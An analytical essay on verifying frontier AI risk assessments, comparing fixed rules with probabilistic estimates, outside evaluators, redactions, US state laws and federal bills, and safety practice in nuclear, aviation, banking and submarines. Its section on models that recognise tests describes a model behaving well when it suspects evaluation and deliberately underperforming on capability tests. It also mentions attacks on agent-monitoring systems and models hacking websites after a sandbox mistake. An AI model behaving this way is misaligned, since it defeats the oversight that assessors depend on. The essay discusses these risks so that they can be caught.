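Most of these arguments concern models that already exist, but a misaligned model could do harm while still in training. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

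The documents should cover how the company trains a model to behave well, contains it, and watches for misconduct. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review procedure. Someone who did not write the documents looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately in a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

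The dissenting report directly answers Leveson's objection, and does so better than asking authors to list their own doubts. How well it works will depend on whether its writer can annoy the training team without repercussions. OpenAI also plans to hold the leaders of a training run responsible for the safety case in their performance reviews, which could make them more careful or more reluctant to record bad news.

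Some of the guidelines are fixed rules. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, without anyone having to estimate how dangerous the underlying problem is. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. The company must also investigate serious incidents of misalignment and publish what it finds.

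These rules address a weakness of a verdict like "very low", which can stand long after the evidence behind it has changed. But they depend on OpenAI to recognise when a discovery invalidates its argument, and everyone with a veto works for the company. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

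## Checking an assessment from outside

An outsider checking a rule-based assessment has to find out whether the company ran the test, whether the model reached the threshold and whether the required safeguard is switched on. Someone with enough access could settle most of this in days. A probabilistic assessment takes longer to check because it can rest on dozens of inputs, many of them opinions, and competent reviewers may reasonably disagree about them.

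### Checking a rule

Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for eleven months without biological filters, which showed that it is harder than it sounds to confirm that a safeguard is on.

A safeguard can also be in use but work badly. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and also found new ones. A reviewer who asked only whether each company monitored its agents would have missed these vulnerabilities.

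About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. Its policy limits the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that every risk report came out on time without checking whether the reports were right. This is a reasonable job for an auditor, as long as readers don't treat the result as a finding about safety.

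Someone checking a rule should ask:

- Which version of the model did the company test, when, and how hard did it try to draw out the model's abilities?
- Did the company say before the test which result would count as crossing the threshold?
- Who graded the answers, and can an outsider see the raw results?
- Does the safeguard respond to a test request sent through every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors?
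- Has the company changed the rule since it last applied it?

### Checking an estimate

An outsider can check a numerical estimate by repeating the calculation, which isn't possible with a rating of "low". To do so, they need the scenarios, a range and source for each input, and a note of which inputs depend on one another. In the event tree for a biological attack, for example, someone who thinks 100 groups a year would try, rather than ten, can change that input and get 0.4 added attacks a year.

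A missing scenario is harder to spot than a wrong input. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so readers often cannot tell which scenarios a total risk estimate leaves out. A company should therefore publish the scenarios it considered and rejected as well as those it counted.

Outsiders may be unable to repeat the measurements behind an estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and reproducing a test may require the model's weights. Results also depend on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and act as an agent. Solaiman pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so a test score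 should come with a description of the harness.

The other way to check an estimate is to compare it with later events. Catastrophes are too rare for this, but a company can publish predictions about more common warning signs. If it gives each of 20 such events a 10% chance of happening within a year, it should expect about two to happen. If six happen, and the events are independent, the chance of six or more under the company's own figures was only about 1%, which is a good reason to distrust its other estimates.

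If a prediction contains secrets, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text that would be different if the text were altered. When the secrets no longer matter, the company can release the original, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash.

Someone checking an estimate should ask:

- Does the company list its scenarios, including those it left out?
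- Where did each input come from, and did the people who supplied it have a stake in the answer?
- Which inputs did the assessors treat as independent, and how much does the total change if they are not?
- Could another team get roughly the same figure from the published material?
- Which predictions could fail within a year, and who will check them?

### What readers can see

Most people can understand a rule that requires filters on any model able to help novices build a known weapon, but they often can't see why the company set the threshold there. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for instance, is a doubling in the rate of progress. The policy does not show how much more dangerous a doubling is than an 80% increase, so people who disagree about this have no calculation to argue over.

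A published risk model exposes those assumptions, but few members of the public can follow a simulation with fifty inputs. Some of the inputs would also help attackers. For example, a table showing that one safeguard misses a third of requests about the hardest step of an attack would help attackers decide what to try, even though defenders could use it to find what needs fixing.

Companies withhold material under both approaches. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to comply with the law and to protect intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but does not limit them to these reasons.

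The most important case of redaction so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described what it removed as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether progress will keep speeding up.

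*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its scaling policy, defended the redactions. McCandlish conceded that they made METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check, but said that rivals could use the details to speed up their own research and that Anthropic had commercial reasons to protect them. The argument is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

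The public version of a report can also give a different impression from the private one. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close Anthropic might be to its own threshold, which does not seem to be a trade secret.

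Readers may be unable to see the evidence behind a report even when nothing in it is redacted. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it had no specific redactions to assess. But the section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which the public could see only in summary.

### Evaluators inside the companies

If the public cannot see the evidence, a company can show it to someone the public might trust. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

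EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls within them.

METR previously worked under weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication. The table compares METR's recent work at Anthropic.

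| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of automated research risks, May 2026 | An unpublished supplement and Anthropic's answers to questions | Veto or redact; it did neither |
| Review of misalignment risks, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Veto or redact; it did neither |
| Study of research acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact anything non-public; it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
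| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Tools and access similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Redact within set categories, but not veto |

An unused veto can still influence a reviewer who wants to publish. Anthropic reduced this problem in the May review by letting METR say publicly, from the start, that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have known to ask why.

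Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms supports the conclusion.

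The usefulness of an outside review depends on its timing as well as the reviewers' access. METR's review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February report came out in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. If a company could make evaluators delay publication, the evaluators' findings would be even more out of date.

Embedded teams are also small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on METR's acceleration study for eleven weeks. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews, so an error in the records could have affected its conclusions.

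Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. On independence, he quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

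Some of this criticism can be answered. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money and can hire staff. Anthropic's policy bars formal external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. The policy doesn't exclude friends, though, and Anthropic still selects the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

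The strongest objection is about authority, because METR is at Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot tell them to leave. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since EconoTimes reports that the company aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

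Giving outside evaluators wider access also gives attackers another target, one that becomes more attractive as the evaluators learn more about unreleased models. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Who chooses the evidence

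Even a reviewer with good access often starts from evidence that the developer selected and interpreted, and that evidence can be flawed. In the staff survey behind Anthropic's February rating, the key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people could have chosen it while each believed the chance was 49%.

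Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But if a company follows up only with the people whose answers suggest danger, any answers that change will tend to make the model look safer. Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in its system card, but METR needed the unpublished questionnaire to see how the survey was worded.

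Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. She instead wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety practices, and scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate.

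Publication would also let readers judge the evaluators. This partly answers Gyges, since METR's friendships matter less if anyone can examine its evidence. But six weeks after Cotra's essay appeared, METR, where she works, had to publish its acceleration study without most of its best evidence. An evaluator can meet her standard only if the company agrees to publication or a law requires it.

### What California and New York require

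California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires companies to publish information. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that has trained a model above the law's compute threshold must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and applies thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

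The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life. It can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Like most company frameworks, it specifies a severity but no acceptable likelihood. It doesn't specify which capability should stop a release or require companies to estimate a probability, so a company can comply by publishing rules, estimates or both.

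SB 53 is probably easier to enforce against a company that breaks a rule in its own framework than against one that publishes a bad estimate. If a company promises a filter and releases the model without it, the state's attorney general can prove the breach. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption would probably cover most low estimates that turned out to be wrong.

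This gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. Readers also have to check which document the state can enforce. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes itself as voluntary and leaves SB 53's specific definitions to separate compliance documents.

SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and material that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The second requirement may be more useful, because an investigator could later compare what a company knew with what it told the public.

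The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the thinking behind California's law. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The checking is less developed, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate and assess models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies early choices that will shape how the law works, such as which companies it covers and how much detail a framework must contain. The level of detail matters most for verification, because a promise to "assess risks regularly" is too vague for anyone to show that a company broke it.

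This field is small. One of the report's writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Applying that ban would have required someone to judge how much risk was reasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban, so New York's law, like California's, is about disclosure.

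### Models that recognise tests

An outsider who has all the records may still be misled if the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. This was one of METR's main doubts about the assessment of Opus 4.6. A model can suspect a test without changing its behavior, but assessors cannot assume this, and a change could greatly affect their results.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 trials and sees no harmful action. By the 3/n rule used earlier for safeguards, the rate of harmful actions is probably below 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials, and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 40 trials provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound on its rate of harmful actions in that case is about 7%, more than twenty times higher. The company would have to run 25,000 trials to get 1,000 informative ones,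 and those might not resemble real use.

A rule that allows release after 1,000 clean trials would do so in either case. An estimate based on the 0.3% figure could be far too low, but the assessor could correct it by adding the rate of suspicion as an input. The writer of a rule would have to specify how much suspicion invalidates a test to get the same protection.

A related weakness of capability tests is that a model may deliberately do badly if it suspects it is being tested. The company may then conclude that the model has not reached the threshold and never add the required safeguards. An estimate of how much the model helps attackers would also be based on a score that is too low.

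Apollo Research lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it may be being tested, among the reasons that testing a finished model is not enough. An embedded evaluator can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its everyday work inside the company, where there may be fewer signs of a test. People who can use only the public product don't have these records. Companies could help them by publishing, with every test result, how often the model identified the situation as a possible test.

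## Dividing the work between rules and estimates

Someone has to choose whether a fixed rule or an estimate determines the response to each danger. Engineers in other hazardous industries have used both for decades, and Touzet and colleagues found that the mix varies widely across five industries. Nuclear and aviation regulators start from fixed requirements and add probabilities, banks do roughly the reverse, and the US Navy uses almost no probabilities to certify its submarines.

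### How four industries do it

Nuclear regulators require a reactor to survive a list of severe events called design basis accidents. In one of them, a large coolant pipe breaks. However rarely such pipes break, the designer must show that the fuel would stay below a fixed temperature even if the worst single failure of the safety equipment happened at the same time.

In 1975 the American *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, estimated the probability of reactor accidents by combining event trees with fault trees. It found that small leaks and operator errors added more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on. Critics said that the study understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the US nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

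Two months later, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. None of these events was extreme by itself, and the fixed list did not include the combination. The accident did much to restore the reputation of probabilistic studies. Analysts now estimate the chance of core damage, then of a radioactive release, then of harm to people outside the plant. A reactor must still survive the design basis accidents, regardless of these estimates.

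Aviation regulators apply both methods to the same equipment. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and engineers must also show that catastrophic failures will happen less than about once in a billion flight-hours. Milder failures may happen more often, so the severity rating determines how much backup equipment a system needs. Boeing rated a malfunction of new flight-control software on its 737 MAX as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The single-failure rule therefore did not apply, and the software could rely on one sensor at a time. The assumption about pilots was mistaken, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

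Since 2013 an international standard has also required airlines and other aviation organisations to search for hazards themselves and rate each one for probability and severity. Regulators had found that following design rules did not prevent accidents in which people, procedures and equipment interacted badly.

A bank decides how much loss it is prepared to risk and uses the loss models described earlier to stay within that amount. Regulators then test the bank against a hypothetical recession, and the result depends heavily on which recession they choose. In the severe scenario that the US Federal Reserve used in 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero. Silicon Valley Bank, which was still exempt from the test, might well have passed it, yet the bank failed in March 2023 after rates rose quickly and its bonds lost value.

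The Navy's SUBSAFE programme began in 1963, after the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. It aims to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. Inspectors accept only "objective quality evidence", a statement of fact that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, so a probability estimate does not qualify. They do not certify a boat without this evidence, no matter who did the work or how well. The Navy also separates responsibility for design, materials and construction so that each group's evidence can be checked independently.

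Engineers use probabilities for submarine technology that has no track record. Touzet and colleagues give the example of fires in new lithium-ion batteries, where estimates helped engineers change the design. By the Navy's standard, a log showing that a filter blocked a test request would count as evidence about an AI model, but a "very low" rating of misalignment risk would not.

### What the safety record can prove

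Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since; the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, was not certified. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 21 more by 2026, so luck cannot explain the difference. But submarines, crews and training also changed over those decades, and the programme reformed design, materials and inspection together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from refusing to certify boats on the basis of probabilities.

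Touzet and colleagues are probably right that risk modelling helped make nuclear power and aviation much safer, but the same problem weakens this broader claim. Flying had been getting safer for decades before the 2013 standard, thanks to better engines, simulators and collision warnings, among other things. Banks had both loss models and stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, and the 737 MAX went through both kinds of assessment before its two fatal crashes. The review also doesn't compare these industries with any that used only one method. Its evidence makes a mixture a sensible default for AI, but it can't show which mixture works best, particularly when the Navy and the banks have settled on nearly opposite ones.

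### What each method leaves out

Suppose a plant has 20 safety components, and each has a 1% chance of being out of order when an accident starts. A rule that the plant must survive any single failure covers 20 cases. It doesn't cover combinations of failures, which include 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If the failures are independent, two or more components will be out of order in about 1.7% of accidents.

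A probabilistic model can include every combination of two or three failures, but only among the components and events that analysts thought to include. Analysts also tend to leave out what they cannot quantify. American nuclear risk studies usually omit sabotage because nobody can say how often a determined group will attack a plant. The regulator instead addresses sabotage with a rule that describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons and whether they have inside help.

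Touzet and colleagues point out that users of FAIR, a leading method for estimating businesses' cyber losses in money, also make assumptions to keep the calculation manageable. They often assume that losses are independent and that extreme ones are rare, which can badly understate the damage from one attack that spreads through many companies.

Sometimes a company has the right estimate but no rule that makes it act. In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, which was designed for a wave of 5.7 metres, and flooded its backup generators. In 2008 the operator's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but managers considered the assumptions unrealistic and asked for more study. A rule requiring a temporary defence within a year of any credible estimate above the design height would have forced a decision.

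### Margins and layers

One standard way engineers guard against what their lists of dangers and their models miss is to add a safety margin. A plant that can survive a pipe break under the worst assumptions should also survive a smaller leak. A margin helps when a listed danger turns out worse than expected, but it seldom helps against a different danger.

The other answer is defence in depth. The US nuclear regulator says that under this approach "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The layers can protect against dangers that nobody listed. The containment building at Three Mile Island was designed with a large pipe break in mind, but it held most of the radioactive material in an accident that its designers had not foreseen.

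*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) recommends defence in depth for AI and describes a 1961 accident in which defence in depth nearly failed. An American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all four would fail in one accident in 100 million. But the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, so only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Common-cause failures like this can also defeat several AI safeguards at once.

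AI companies now describe their protections as layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protections against misuse after release. A rule can require such layers, and an inspector can count them. But three layers that share a weakness would satisfy the rule just as well as three independent ones, so someone still has to estimate how likely the layers are to fail together.

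### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear engineers know the physics of a reactor and have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. AI developers have nothing similar for a language model, which they train rather than assemble from parts with known failure rates. Every copy of a model also has the same flaws, so a jailbreak that works on one copy will work on the rest, whereas when a valve sticks in one reactor, the valves in other reactors usually keep working.

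Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because attackers adapt, victims often don't disclose losses, and data soon goes out of date. But it is not encouraging for advocates of estimates, because CVSS scores mostly measure how severe a software flaw is rather than how likely anyone is to exploit it.

The comparison with older industries works best for the equipment around a model, such as servers, network connections, access lists and logs, because people designed these parts and can test them separately. An engineer can check whether a sandbox has an internet connection much as an inspector can check whether a valve closes. Anthropic's models hacked real websites after a configuration mistake gave them internet access. A simple connection test from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed the mistake before the evaluation began.

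### Proofs of safety

Touzet and colleagues propose a dual approach for AI. Independent experts would audit developers' estimates, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues also want proofs for harms whose probability "must be zero." These proofs would require research into provably safe designs and into interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

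"Guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024, has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the model would be equations for how electricity flows. The specification might be that no line carries more than its safe load, and the verifier would reject any command that could overload a line.

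Proving that a system meets a safety specification is plausible for a power grid because engineers know the equations. For a general-purpose model that answers questions about viruses, the specification would have to be something like "no answer helps anyone start an epidemic". Whether an answer does so depends on who reads it, what else that person knows and what equipment they have, and nobody can write that down as mathematics. This problem would remain even if proofs became easy to produce.

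A proof also covers only what its model includes. In 2009 researchers proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, met its specification, assuming that the hardware behaved correctly. In 2018 other researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets by exploiting how processors save time. The proof did not address such attacks, but it was still valuable because it ruled out whole classes of software error.

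The demand for zero probability therefore seems too strong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", and the engineering record supports him. When a harm is intolerable, a developer can come closest to guaranteeing against it by not building or releasing the model.

Narrower guarantees are more realistic. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and a device on the only network connection limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the weights out takes at least a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. This holds however capable the thief or the model is. Anthropic included limits on outgoing data among the protections it activated in May 2025. The guarantee depends on there being no other connection and on nobody physically removing a copy, but inspectors can check both. Developers could get useful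 proofs about components like this long before anyone can prove something about a model's goals.

### How to allocate a risk

An assessor can decide how to treat a risk by considering how severe and reversible the harm is, whether someone can check the condition a rule would depend on, whether data exist, and how fast the facts change.

Reversibility comes first because it determines how much harm a mistake does. In the running example, the unprotected model adds 0.04 attacks a year. If the company released it by mistake and withdrew it after a month, that would add about 0.003 expected attacks. If the company instead published the weights and attackers found them useful for five years, that would add 0.2, sixty times as many. An irreversible step deserves a fixed rule with a wide margin, even if the rule sacrifices some benefits. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business,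 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps it sees in AI regulation.

A rule is only useful if someone can check its condition. Assessors can check that a filter runs on every route to the model, but not that the model has no harmful goals. When they can't check the dangerous condition itself, they should look for a related one they can check, such as whether the model can reach the internet.

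The case for using an estimate is stronger when the data are good, but a rough estimate from poor data may still be enough to choose a rule. In the earlier simulation, the unprotected model fell below the limit in only about one result in a thousand. "This model needs filters" can therefore be a fixed rule, since nearly every plausible estimate supports it. Whether two layers of filters are enough is less clear, because the answer depended on whether the layers shared a weakness, and a fixed rule of "two layers" would hide the assumption made about that.

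Fast-changing facts are a reason to keep details out of the rule. The rule can state the required result, such as stopping a certain class of attacker, and leave the list of controls to a technical annex that expires after six or twelve months. The expiry date is useful because rules without one tend to stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply.

Rules and estimates will sometimes conflict. For severe and irreversible harms, a new estimate should be grounds for tightening a rule at once, but for loosening it only at a scheduled review that includes people with no stake in the next launch. As a result, a filter that blocks useful medical research may stay in place for months after the evidence against it has become convincing. For reversible harms, that delay is probably not justified, and a new estimate should be grounds for loosening a rule at once too.

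### Three cases

| | Weight security | Biological misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | No, stolen copies are permanent | A company can cut off access but not stop an epidemic | Possibly not |
| Can anyone check the condition? | Mostly | Filters yes, help to novices only roughly | Containment yes, hidden goals no |
| Are there data? | Some on criminals, little on states | Some on ability, very little on attackers | Minor incidents only |
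| How fast do the facts change? | Over months | Within days, when a jailbreak spreads | With each model, or during training |
| What a rule should settle | Which attackers the defences must stop | Filters on every route | Containment, logging and shutdown |
| What an estimate should settle | How much theft adds to total risk | Where the threshold lies and how fast to fix jailbreaks | How much access the model gets |

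Weight security is the area best suited to rules. Like the nuclear regulator, a developer can name the attackers it must withstand, then hire people to attack its systems with the same resources. But the controls needed against those attackers keep changing, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that one company gave this in its framework as a reason for leaving its security measures unspecified. That is a fair reason to revise the list of controls often, but it doesn't justify having no list, since outsiders can't check whether a developer meets a security level that doesn't specify any measures. The developer also needs to estimate the chance of theft, because a 5% yearly chance was enough to put the model in the running example over its limit.

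Addressing biological misuse requires both rules and estimates at almost every step. A rule should require filters to stay on for contractors and staff as well as customers, because the harm from leaving them off is large under any reasonable assumption. The capability threshold should be based on an estimate, as should the time allowed for fixing a jailbreak, which depends on how long an attack takes to prepare.

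Misalignment fits neither method well. The harm might be irreversible, which calls for a rule, but nobody can check a model for hidden goals. The best available rules cover the safeguards around the model. A developer can require isolated test environments, complete logs, a tested way to shut the model down, and a halt when monitoring stops working. The developer can apply these rules without knowing the model's goals, although a capable enough model might defeat some of them.

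The developer still has to decide how much access to give the model, and for that it needs an explicit probability with a wide range, even if giving one is uncomfortable. The estimate should be able to restrict access, but it should not be enough by itself to remove a containment rule, because its most important input, whether the model can hide its goals from the tests, is also the least certain. Containment will slow companies down more as they rely on models for more of their work.

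### What the American proposals choose

As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much they would specify in advance.

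Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would fix the least, since it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license to assess developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, supported the original version because it would draw on specialists' expertise and limit direct government intervention to imminent catastrophic risks. But an assessor that depends on developers for business may hesitate to fail one. To address this, the July version required a federal watchdog to report every year on whether these organisations were independent of the industry, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. It also allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

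In the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Trahan's office, the definition of catastrophic risk excluded information publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore discount information people can find in a library, but not information they can get only from a rival's model. This baseline rules out the argument that a release is harmless because it adds little to the risk from rivals' models, which would otherwise let total risk rise with each release.

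Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. This requirement is a fixed rule that anyone can check, but the decision to grant a licence depends on evidence from independent verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards before internal or external use. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, limit how fast capabilities grow or how fast developers increase the inputs to their models. Capability growth is much harder to measure than inputs, as the wide range in METR's estimate for Anthropic showed. A limit on inputs would be cruder, but a regulator could count chips and computing hours to show that a company had broken it.

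All three proposals would let the government stop a model in an emergency. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. An official using it would have only days or hours to judge the likelihood of harm, probably with the company disputing every step. Agreeing beforehand on events that trigger at least a temporary halt, such as a model copying itself outside the company, would make that decision easier to make and to defend in court.

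The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July, relies almost entirely on a rule. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A regulator could test this ability with a drill. Like the containment building, the ability would help against dangers nobody had listed, but only for copies the developer still controls.

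*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months, and federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards. This resembles the companies' own approach, since Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. But the government would choose the levels, which would remove the conflict of interest in letting a developer decide when its own rules apply. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate for the same change.

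The proposal takes its hazard scale from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and from the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The Department of Energy can assign a category largely by measuring the amount of radioactive material in a building, but no measurement of an AI model is nearly as informative. The framework also contains no numerical limit on risk, so the agencies would have no common standard for making a given level equally strict for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic has worked on this problem since 2023, so six months is a short time to solve it.

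In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that combines mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators with limits on the speed of AI development. Under this legislation, the government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

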